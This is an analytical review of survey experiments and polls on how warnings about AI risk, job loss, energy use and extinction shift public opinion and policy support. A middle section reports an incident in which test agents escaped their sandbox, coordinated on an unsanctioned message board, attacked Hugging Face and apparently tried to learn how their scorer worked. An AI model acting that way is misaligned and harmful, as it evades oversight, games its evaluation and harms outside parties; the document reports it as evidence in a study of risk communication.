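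Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed surveys before and after the talk. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
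| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Soares and Kestin recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only jump from 50% (the 40–60% range) to 70% (the 60–80% range). A few people near the middle of the group can cause such a jump. Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose by about 6 points, similar to the rise in the Observatory's first study, although the event lasted an hour and the Observatory's items were much shorter.

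The final 70% is weak evidence of public opinion, because the audience chose to attend a talk about a book with a very alarming title. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement about global priority, compared with 93% of the audience before the talk. Starting at 93% also left little room for an increase. The rise to 96% amounts to two or three people, though the number who agreed strongly rose by about eleven.

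The 70% estimate also covers disempowerment, since the question asked about both that and extinction. The question about global priority mentions only extinction, but almost everyone already agreed with it before Soares spoke. The survey therefore gives no reason to prefer one framing to the other.

People who knew less about the subject changed more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
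|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is believable, since people who have heard an argument many times have less to learn from hearing it again. But Soares and Kestin asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who changed her mind because of the talk might conclude that she had known little before, which would create some of the pattern. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

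Forty others answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk left early, the results from those who answered both surveys would overstate the change. If all 40 had kept their original views, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4, so dropout alone probably does not explain the result.

Kestin raised counterarguments during the discussion, asking Soares, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, whereas in the AI Impacts survey counterarguments turned a slight rise into a fall. Soares could reply to objections as they came up, which isn't possible with a written list. This fits the suggestion that a warning needs a reply to its critics, but the audiences were too different for the comparison to establish it. Researchers could test the idea by randomly giving people an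 argument alone, with counterarguments, or with counterarguments and replies.

### Asking people whether they have changed

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives, each read one of four texts about AI risk. He asked them only afterwards whether their concern about catastrophic risks had changed. Of the participants, 79% reported greater concern, with 27% slightly more concerned and 52% moderately or much more concerned.

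Only 20% of people in the main AI Impacts round raised their probability estimates, although they had also read a short argument. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wilson asked about concern rather than probability, but the way Wilson asked probably also explains part of the gap. Someone who would have given separate ratings of 6 out of 10 before and after reading can still say that she is "slightly more concerned", perhaps because the text was interesting or because this seems the polite answer.

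The answer options also encouraged reports of greater concern. Participants could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", so someone unsure how the text had affected her could pick "slightly more" but not "slightly less".

Wilson calculated an effect size of 0.228 for concern and took it to mean that the texts had a moderate effect on readers. But the statistic he used, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four groups differed from each other. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount, or if none had any effect.

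One of Wilson's texts, on expert opinion, mentioned that most AI researchers in a survey gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Wilson found that 80% of readers said the text made them more concerned and nobody said less, whereas a similar figure may have lowered estimates in the AI Impacts survey. Wilson's text also described an open letter calling for a pause. Wilson didn't ask for probabilities, so readers had no number of their own to compare with the experts'.

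A story about gradually losing control to AI had the highest average scores for both concern and support for regulation. On a scale from −1 (less) to 3 (much more), it scored 1.88 for concern, while the other three texts scored between 1.24 and 1.52. With 25 readers per text, the differences among the four were not statistically significant (P = 0.18). The most similar AI Impacts argument, that humans will hand their decisions to AI because AI makes better ones, got only middling results. Wilson's readers also spent the most time on the story, just over four minutes including the questions, so its length or plot may have raised its scores as much as the loss-of-control theme did.

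## Experiments with articles on benefits, risks and environmental costs

AI Impacts and Wilson tested arguments about catastrophe, and their surveys contain little about policy. Other researchers have run randomized experiments with texts about AI's benefits or more everyday risks and asked which policies people support.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a nationally representative sample of Americans read text that presented AI either as "social progress" or as a "Pandora's box". People who read the hopeful text gave answers more favorable to AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference.

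This result is the difference in support between readers of the two texts, so support may have risen after the hopeful text, fallen after the alarming one, or both. It also doesn't show which danger readers had in mind, because "Pandora's box" could refer to almost any irreversible harm.

### Why one article can't separate two risks

Suppose an article warns that AI will cause mass unemployment and that a superintelligence could escape human control. On a ten-point scale, its readers' average support for regulation is 0.4 points higher than the control group's. Either warning could be responsible for the increase. To find out which, researchers would have to test two more articles, each with only one of the warnings.

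| Average support (invented) | No superintelligence warning | Superintelligence warning |
|---|---|---|
| **No job warning** | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Job warning** | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In these invented results, the job warning accounts for the whole effect. A researcher who tested only the combined article would have just two of the four averages, 6.0 and 6.4, and would have got the same two if the superintelligence warning had caused the whole effect.

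Four groups also show whether the warnings reinforce each other:

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{both} - \text{superintelligence only}) - (\text{jobs only} - \text{neither})$$

In the table, the interaction is (6.4 − 6.0) − (6.4 − 6.0) = 0, so the job warning has the same effect with or without the other warning. Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 2.5, the average effect of the job warning has a standard error of 0.11, because all 2,000 people contribute to the estimate. The interaction has a standard error of 0.22, and researchers would need 8,000 people to reduce it to 0.11.

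### Warnings that come with a promise

In an experiment in late 2024, Battiston and colleagues had people in the United States, Germany and Italy read one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

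They then asked people whether politicians should intervene and had them write down arguments for their answer. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Statement | Want intervention | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect, but it also included a promise of policies to protect workers and ensure a fair transition. Readers may have wanted politicians to intervene because they worried about jobs or because they liked the promise. The Existential Risk Observatory's news items had the same problem when they included arguments for a pause.

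The results for specific policies are harder to explain by worry alone. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. If worry about jobs were the main reason, the pessimistic statement should have raised support clearly more than the others. Perhaps reading any political statement about AI makes people more willing to choose a policy. The statements did differ on narrower measures. Readers of the pessimistic statement supported taxing robots more than readers of the optimistic one did, while the optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points.

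The petition results in Battiston and colleagues' paper give campaigners little reason to stop warning about AI, despite the paper's title. The paper emphasizes a fall of about 3 percentage points in willingness to sign, but this fall came after the non-pessimistic statements. A larger problem for campaigners is that almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% went on to sign one on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

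### Energy use as a single harm

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about one present harm, AI's use of energy. Their experiment includes a comparison with a control group, which is missing from the published account of the British trial in which environmental harms came first. After exclusions, their analysis covers 2,142 Americans recruited on Prolific, with about 430 in each of five groups.

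Two groups read a negative message, which said that putting AI into every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland, and that AI's worldwide consumption could become comparable to that of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden. Two other groups read a positive message, which said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. In each pair, one group's message cited a scientist or scientific study and the other's cited a news article. The control group read nothing.

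Participants answered most questions on a scale from −100 to 100. The effects below combine the scientist and news versions and adjust for differences between participants, such as age and earlier use of AI.

| Outcome | Control average | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
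| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Both messages strongly changed what people believed about AI and the environment, which is unsurprising because they had just read the claim they were asked about. The effects on their views about regulation were much smaller and less certain.

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it. The one-sided P value was 0.069 for the positive message, which is not statistically significant, and 0.027 for the negative message. A one-sided P value counts only chance results in the direction the researchers predicted. One-sided tests are legitimate here because the predictions were preregistered, but a standard two-sided test gives 0.053 for the negative message, or 0.10 without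 adjusting for differences between participants. The project also had ten primary hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, which the effects on environmental beliefs easily meet but neither effect on regulation does.

Comparing the two messages directly gives stronger evidence. Support for regulation was 9.7 points higher after the negative message than after the positive one (p < 0.001). This comparison also avoids a weakness of Hoes and Gilardi's control group, because both groups being compared had just read about AI. What people read about AI's environmental impact therefore probably affects their support for regulation, although it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the positive message lowering support and how much from the negative message raising it.

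The two messages also differed in topic, which may explain part of the gap. The positive message was about energy systems in buildings, and the negative one was about chatbots such as ChatGPT. The subsidies would pay for the kind of technology described favorably in the positive message, which probably explains why that message affected support for subsidies more than support for regulation. A closer comparison would use messages about the costs and benefits of the same technology.

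A message about a single harm can affect policy views through more than one belief. The negative message never mentioned AI's effect on humanity, but readers became more pessimistic about that effect (P = 0.001). They also expected to use chatbots less over the next six months. Some may have supported stricter rules because they had come to dislike AI in general, not because they were worried about electricity.

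The effects might be smaller in the wider population. Brodeur and colleagues describe their sample as representative, but the control group leaned slightly toward thinking that AI would help the environment. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (October 2025) found that Americans were nearly twice as likely to say AI would hurt the environment as to say it would help. In that poll, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, more than for meat production, air travel or cryptocurrencies. People who already think AI harms the environment have less to learn from the negative message. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the control group also used chatbots more than once or twice a week on average, so it may have been unusually favorable to AI.

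Brodeur and colleagues departed from their preregistered plan in several ways. They adjusted for working hours and frequency of AI use, which they had left out of the planned models, and they didn't run the planned comparisons between subgroups, such as people with more or less trust in scientists. They also relaxed an exclusion rule. They had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't name AI and the environment as the study's two topics, but people in the control group, who had read nothing about the environment, were more likely to answer "employment". Excluding them would have made the control group less comparable with the others, so the change was sensible. Following the original plan gives generally similar results, although the negative message's effect on subsidies is no longer significant.

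### Scientists and journalists

The source made little difference. The negative message lowered beliefs about AI's environmental benefits by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited a news article. The positive message raised them by 20.4 points with the scientist and 20.7 with the news article.

The gap looks larger on regulation, where the scientist version of the negative message raised support by 7.6 points and the news version by 3.3. Only the first effect was statistically significant. The 4.3-point gap between the two versions has a standard error of roughly 3.2 points and a P value of about 0.2, so the result doesn't show that scientists are more persuasive.

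The source clearly affected only one outcome, people's preference for AI-enabled fridges, where the positive message worked better when it came from scientists (P = 0.036). The 14 outcomes and two kinds of message gave 28 such comparisons, enough to expect one or two false positives if the source never mattered.

This is somewhat surprising, because the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100, compared with 47 for news media. But the two versions differed by only a few words, and the news version also reported research findings, so readers may have attributed the findings to researchers in both cases. The experiment also provides little evidence about other messengers, such as AI company leaders.

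### Effects on a common scale

Brodeur and colleagues used a 200-point scale and Battiston and colleagues measured percentages, so their raw effects aren't comparable. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the answers puts them on a common scale. Brodeur and colleagues don't report standard deviations for these outcomes, but their standard errors allow an estimate. For regulation, with 859 people reading a negative message and 426 in the control group, it is:

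$$\text{SD} \approx \frac{3.02}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{859}+\frac{1}{426}}} \approx 51$$

For a yes-or-no answer that 64% of people give, the standard deviation is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, or 48 percentage points. The negative message's effect of 5.4 points is therefore about 0.11 standard deviations. The pessimistic statement's effect of 6.7 points is about 0.14 standard deviations.

| Message | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
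|---|---|---|
| Negative, environment | Beliefs about AI and the environment | −0.50 |
| | Support for environmental rules | +0.11 |
| Positive, environment | Beliefs about AI and the environment | +0.35 |
| | Support for environmental rules | −0.08 |
| | Support for subsidies | +0.28 |
| Pessimistic, economy | Demand for intervention | +0.14 |
| Balanced, economy | Demand for intervention | +0.08 |
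| Optimistic, economy | Demand for intervention | −0.05 |

These figures don't show that economic warnings work better than environmental ones. The 95% confidence interval for the negative message's effect on regulation runs from about zero to 0.22, which includes 0.14. The experiments also covered different policies in different countries, and the economic statement included a promise of a remedy.

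In the environmental experiment, the negative message changed beliefs almost five times as much as it changed support for regulation. One reason may be that support for stricter rules was already fairly high. Another may be that people can accept that AI uses a lot of electricity without wanting the government to act.

### Isolating job loss and bias

Experiments on job loss also find small effects on policy views. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group received no timeline. The three texts described the same harm, so a difference between these groups would show the effect of the date.

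People who read one of the timelines became modestly more worried about unemployment on average. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release, says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The second statement is more specific and doesn't support the idea that urgent warnings are more frightening. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining or a universal basic income. Campaigners for these policies probably need to do more than warn that job losses are close.

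Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, asked directly about regulating AI. Participants read news about how technology would affect either routine jobs or white-collar ones, while a placebo group read neither. The average effects were again modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. This differs from the Harvard book talk, where people who already knew the subject well changed their views least. But the two studies measured different kinds of knowledge, and someone who understands technology may still be new to arguments about extinction.

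Isolating the effect of a warning about bias is harder, because many people need an explanation of how AI can be biased. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three waves of experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. One message warned that AI can amplify bias in society and explained that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data. Comparing people who read this message with a control group that read nothing would mix the effects of the warning and the explanation.

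That explanation could have its own effect. In a pilot with 250 people, two such definitions made participants less inclined to think of AI as conscious. Some participants in the first wave read only a definition, and comparing them with those who also read about bias would come much closer to isolating the warning's effect. The institute's planned analysis instead compared each message with the group that read nothing.

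### Which rules people prefer

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) varied the proposed regulation instead of the description of risk. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal had three randomly assigned features: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether it was national or international. This conjoint design estimates how much each feature affects people's choices.

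Respondents cared most about safety, and were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put it first than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). Preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Americans preferred safety and government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

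Participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in each area before they chose, so the experiment can't show which description of risk makes people want regulation. People who considered AI riskier preferred safety more strongly, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't randomize how risky AI seemed. Some of them may be cautious about new technology in general, and would prefer safety whatever a campaign told them about AI.

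## Loss-of-control messages before and after a real incident

Messages in earlier experiments mostly described loss of control as something that might happen one day. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

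Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on July 28 and 29, and again on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies. The second replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and the firm reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect".

### What a dial records

Participants typically turn their dials between 0 (unconvincing) and 100 (convincing) as they listen, and software averages each group's readings from moment to moment. The readings below are invented.

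| Passage | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| AI is costing people their jobs | 68 | 71 |
| The heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe | 46 | 63 |
| Companies must be able to switch their AI off | 74 | 78 |

Here the moderator would probably ask conservatives about the second passage. A reading of 46 could mean they doubt AI could cause a catastrophe, or distrust the people giving the warning. Discussion can help separate these reasons, although people in a group may follow whoever speaks first.

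Like a MaxDiff pick, a high reading may only show that someone already agreed with the message. The reading also depends on the order of the script, since everyone hears the third passage after the first two.

### Company leaders as messengers

The first script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, although conservatives don't seem less worried about AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Distrust of the messengers is therefore a plausible reason for the gap. Another is that conservatives may worry about risks such as job losses but doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

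Listeners may find a warning about AI more believable when it comes from someone who sells it, because the warning seems to go against the speaker's interests, or they may take it as a boast about how powerful the product is. The argument from expert opinion also came last in the AI Impacts survey, though that may have been because of its wording.

Technology executives might work better as the target of a message than as its source. *UK Compass*, which draws on a December 2025 British survey, reports that reining in the power of tech billionaires was the only framing of AI regulation in the survey that united Green voters with voters for Reform, a right-wing party. But Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes it harder to mobilize people, so such a message could backfire.

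### The script that Engagious recommends

Engagious began with a hypothesis about the best order for a script: start with harms that people already worry about, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and then propose regulation. It had not expected to need a real incident as well. The script it now recommends has four steps:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
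2. The Hugging Face attack, as an example of AI escaping its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacking others and deceiving people.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific rules, on the grounds that the leading AI companies don't take safety seriously.

The script proposes six rules:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
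- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens have more say over data centers.

Most participants in the second round had not heard of the attack before their session, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future problems as fearmongering.

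The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious suggests the films gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it a problem that most people know of an AI takeover only from films. Both could be right, because a film may make a danger easy to picture but hard to believe until something similar happens.

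Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestricted, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. In terms of Witte's theory of fear appeals, both groups doubted the remedy, so a campaign might need to explain how the rules would work as well as why they are necessary.

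### Several changes at once

Engagious changed more than the argument for catastrophic risk between the two rounds.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face attack |
| Link to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Effect of AI on its users | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |

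The new line about dehumanization scored much better than the old one, because users didn't think AI was making them dumber. The new line may also have made people more sympathetic to the rest of the script. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts, so the rounds could also have attracted different kinds of people. News coverage of the attack is a less likely explanation, because most participants first heard about the attack in the session.

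Chance is harder to rule out, because the published findings include no dial scores or group sizes. Suppose 20 conservatives took part in each round, and their readings had a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the difference between the rounds would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{20}+\frac{25^2}{20}} \approx 7.9$$

The average reading would then have to rise by about 16 points for the change to be statistically significant, even with random assignment. The real rise may have been larger, but nobody can check this from the published findings.

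At most, the results suggest that conservatives were more receptive to the second script's case for catastrophic risk than to the first's. The attack is the most plausible reason, since it replaced the part of the script that conservatives had rejected. Engagious has less support for its advice to start with present harms, because it does not report trying another order. It could test that advice by randomly assigning some people to hear about the attack first.

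An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that a message needs a real incident to be compelling. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that the most compelling of several stories was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. But it also described a deadly weapon, and its subject may have mattered more than whether it was true.

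According to the analysis, whether a story focused on one victim or a group affected concern only through how vivid the story seemed. After accounting for vividness and perceived control, the type of victim had no detectable effect on concern (P = 0.42). But *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* is inconsistent about which type of story was more vivid. It describes stories about individuals as less vivid than stories about groups, then presents this as support for the usual finding that individuals move people more. The study therefore doesn't establish that campaigners need an individual victim.

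METR thought the agents behind the attack were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The attack shows that AI agents can get past their restrictions and harm outsiders, which makes a wider loss of control easier to believe. It is much weaker evidence for the script's third step, that AI would kill everyone, and a listener who has just heard about a real attack may not notice how much further that step goes.

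Engagious also tested an opposition script, which promised exponential improvements in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, but the AI industry could write a better script. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study by the consultancy Teneo that included a randomized survey of 2,004 British adults, found that modest promises of shorter waiting times and greater efficiency in the National Health Service persuaded people more than dramatic visions of AI transforming society. A script in favor of safety rules might do less well against an opponent who promised faster hospital appointments.

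### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

First-round participants backed all six rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign meant only to win agreement with these rules may not need the argument about catastrophe.

Polling from before the attack supports the same conclusion. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published in June by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. It also reports that 84% wanted Congress to make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed. Both were agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to attract agreement. Most of the institute's policy questions instead set each option against its strongest objection, and support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

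Even the best script could not raise the 86% figure by much. It might still make people consider the rules more important or do more to get them adopted, but Engagious reports neither outcome. The horror participants felt may not do much to make them act. In the British trial described in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This correlation doesn't show that making people angry would get them to act, but it is a reason to measure anger separately from fear in the next test.

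### Loss of control against extinction

The Engagious scripts don't help to choose between loss-of-control and extinction framings, because the second script combined an AI system escaping its restrictions with several kinds of future catastrophe, and every participant in that round heard the whole script. There appears to be no published randomized experiment since mid-2026 that directly compares a loss-of-control message with an extinction message.

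The Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted a moratorium on advanced AI, ran the closest test of individual phrases in June 2023. It was looking for an alternative to "God-like AI", which had been poorly received, especially by older people. The test compared how concerning people found each phrase and how much they agreed with it.

| Phrase | Concern compared with "godlike AI" | Agreement compared with "godlike AI" |
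|---|---|---|
| "uncontrollable AI" | Higher | Lower |
| "killer AI" | Higher | Lower |
| "superintelligent AI species" | Lower | Higher |
| "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" | Lower | Higher |

None of the alternatives did better on both measures, so the campaign kept "godlike AI" as a working term, especially for younger audiences. It also found that this spelling did better than "God-like AI".

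"Uncontrollable AI" is close to a loss-of-control framing and "killer AI" to an extinction framing, but the campaign reported only that both were more alarming and less agreeable than "godlike AI". It didn't report which of the two did better, how many people took part or how it chose them. The apparent trade-off between alarm and agreement is plausible and resembles Roniger's finding that readers considered the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one. But a phrase conveys little about the danger, and a full message might make "uncontrollable AI" more believable by explaining how people could lose control.

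Other randomized studies address the question indirectly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines how describing AI in human terms affects agreement with concerns about humans losing control to AI, so loss of control is an outcome rather than a message. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) tests how the idea of an autonomous or sentient AI affects perceived harm and support for banning advanced AI. Autonomy is part of what makes loss of control frightening, but an autonomous system can remain under human control.

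The British trial in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 doesn't seem to settle the question either. Social Change Lab, which ran the trial, listed AI warfare among the example harms in its Manifund funding proposal but did not list loss of control separately. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* cites research by the same group that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding fits the high score for the nerve agent story and suggests that people may respond more to a specific way of being killed than to the word "extinction".

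Recruitment figures from the campaign group PauseAI give some evidence of what people do outside a survey. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 per week after the Hugging Face attack. They then reached 681 in the week when researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

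Almost seven times as many people joined PauseAI after Coxon's extinction warning as after the loss-of-control incident, but the warning may not explain the whole difference. It came after weeks of alarming news, and PauseAI organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin the same week. The messenger may also have mattered, since an employee who quits gives up a job and a chief executive who stays does not. Still, the figures suggest that extinction warnings can move some people to act, though people who volunteer for such a group are far from typical.

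A direct experiment could describe the same AI system escaping human control and change only the ending. In one version people survive but never regain power, and in the other everyone dies. A control group would read about an unrelated subject. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between the two warnings, at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

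$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The environmental and economic warnings in earlier experiments changed support for regulation or intervention by a little over 0.1 standard deviations, compared with reading nothing. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two endings would require about 1,570 people per group. The endings are so similar that the true difference could easily be half as large, which would require about 6,270 per group.

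## Polls that word the risk in different ways

Opinion polls show how much measured concern depends on the wording of the question, though they can't replace a direct experiment on the two endings. In 2026, one American poll found that about a quarter of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and another found that almost three-quarters of adults are concerned that it could threaten human survival. These results are compatible because the first measures belief that extinction is likely, while the second measures concern that a threat to survival is possible.

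### One pollster's questions in 2023

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults on Prolific. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated how the answers varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, and weighted these estimates to match the US population. On June 2 and 3, just after the extinction statement came out, Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 people in the same way.

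| Question | Month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | June | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| How much do you worry about AI's negative effects in your daily life? | April | 28% a fair amount or more |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | April | 22% moderately likely or more |
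| How likely is it within ten years? | April | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Which threat is most likely to cause human extinction? | April | 4% chose AI |

A person can agree with the statement without thinking extinction is likely. The 4% in the last row is low partly because respondents could choose only one threat. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and the results don't separate people who considered AI a close second from people who found the idea absurd. When YouGov let people pick up to three threats that year, about 17% picked AI or robots.

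In an earlier YouGov poll, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities thought such answers could mix people's views of how likely and severe the risk was with how anxious they actually felt, so it asked about worry in daily life instead.

In June, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1% and the median was 15%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 26%. A journalist could report any of these three figures as the public's view. Elsey and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution instead, and doubt that respondents fully understand what their percentages imply.

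Polls that use the same wording can also get different results. Another 2023 poll, of voters, found 70% agreement with the extinction statement, 11 points higher. The difference may come from the sample, the answer options or the earlier questions.

Support for a pause on some AI research also varied. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favor and 25% against, and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause, while one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000. It also told them that other leaders disagreed.

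The added disagreement probably wasn't the main reason support was lower in the Rethink Priorities poll. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and support was still 60%, with 21% opposed. Rethink Priorities had more neutral respondents (20%), but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among those who took a side, support was 67% (51/(51 + 25)), compared with 74% (60/(60 + 21)) in that YouGov version.

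Polls on regulation differed even more. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favored a federal AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months later and found 70% in favor. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more alarming, and its respondents were gloomier about AI, but the description doesn't seem to have increased support for a regulator.

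### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Agreeing with the statement published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) means accepting both that AI could cause extinction and that this risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. To find out which part people rejected, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers. Its paper, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One answer could contain several reasons.

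| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | AI is nowhere near as serious as nuclear war |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that use AI against their own people are more dangerous |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
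| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | A machine without emotions has no reason to take over |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | People watch too many films |

Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war, but some of them may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI, so campaigners might do better to leave the comparison out. But without it, readers might not realize that the warning is about human survival. Rethink Priorities raises both possibilities but did not test them. It could do so by randomly assigning people to read the statement with or without the words about pandemics and nuclear war.

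Only about 80 of the 1,101 respondents (7%) wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. The other 93% didn't necessarily think it could. People usually answer an open question with the first reason that comes to mind, so someone preoccupied with climate change may answer without considering whether AI could kill everyone.

Among people who disagreed, younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems matter more (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data, so it needs confirmation in a larger sample.

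One person who said "not yet" had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that everyone was still here 39 years later. Many in this group treated the weakness of current AI as reason enough not to worry, without saying whether AI might soon improve or how long preparations would take. This objection may be less common now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, but no pollster seems to have asked again.

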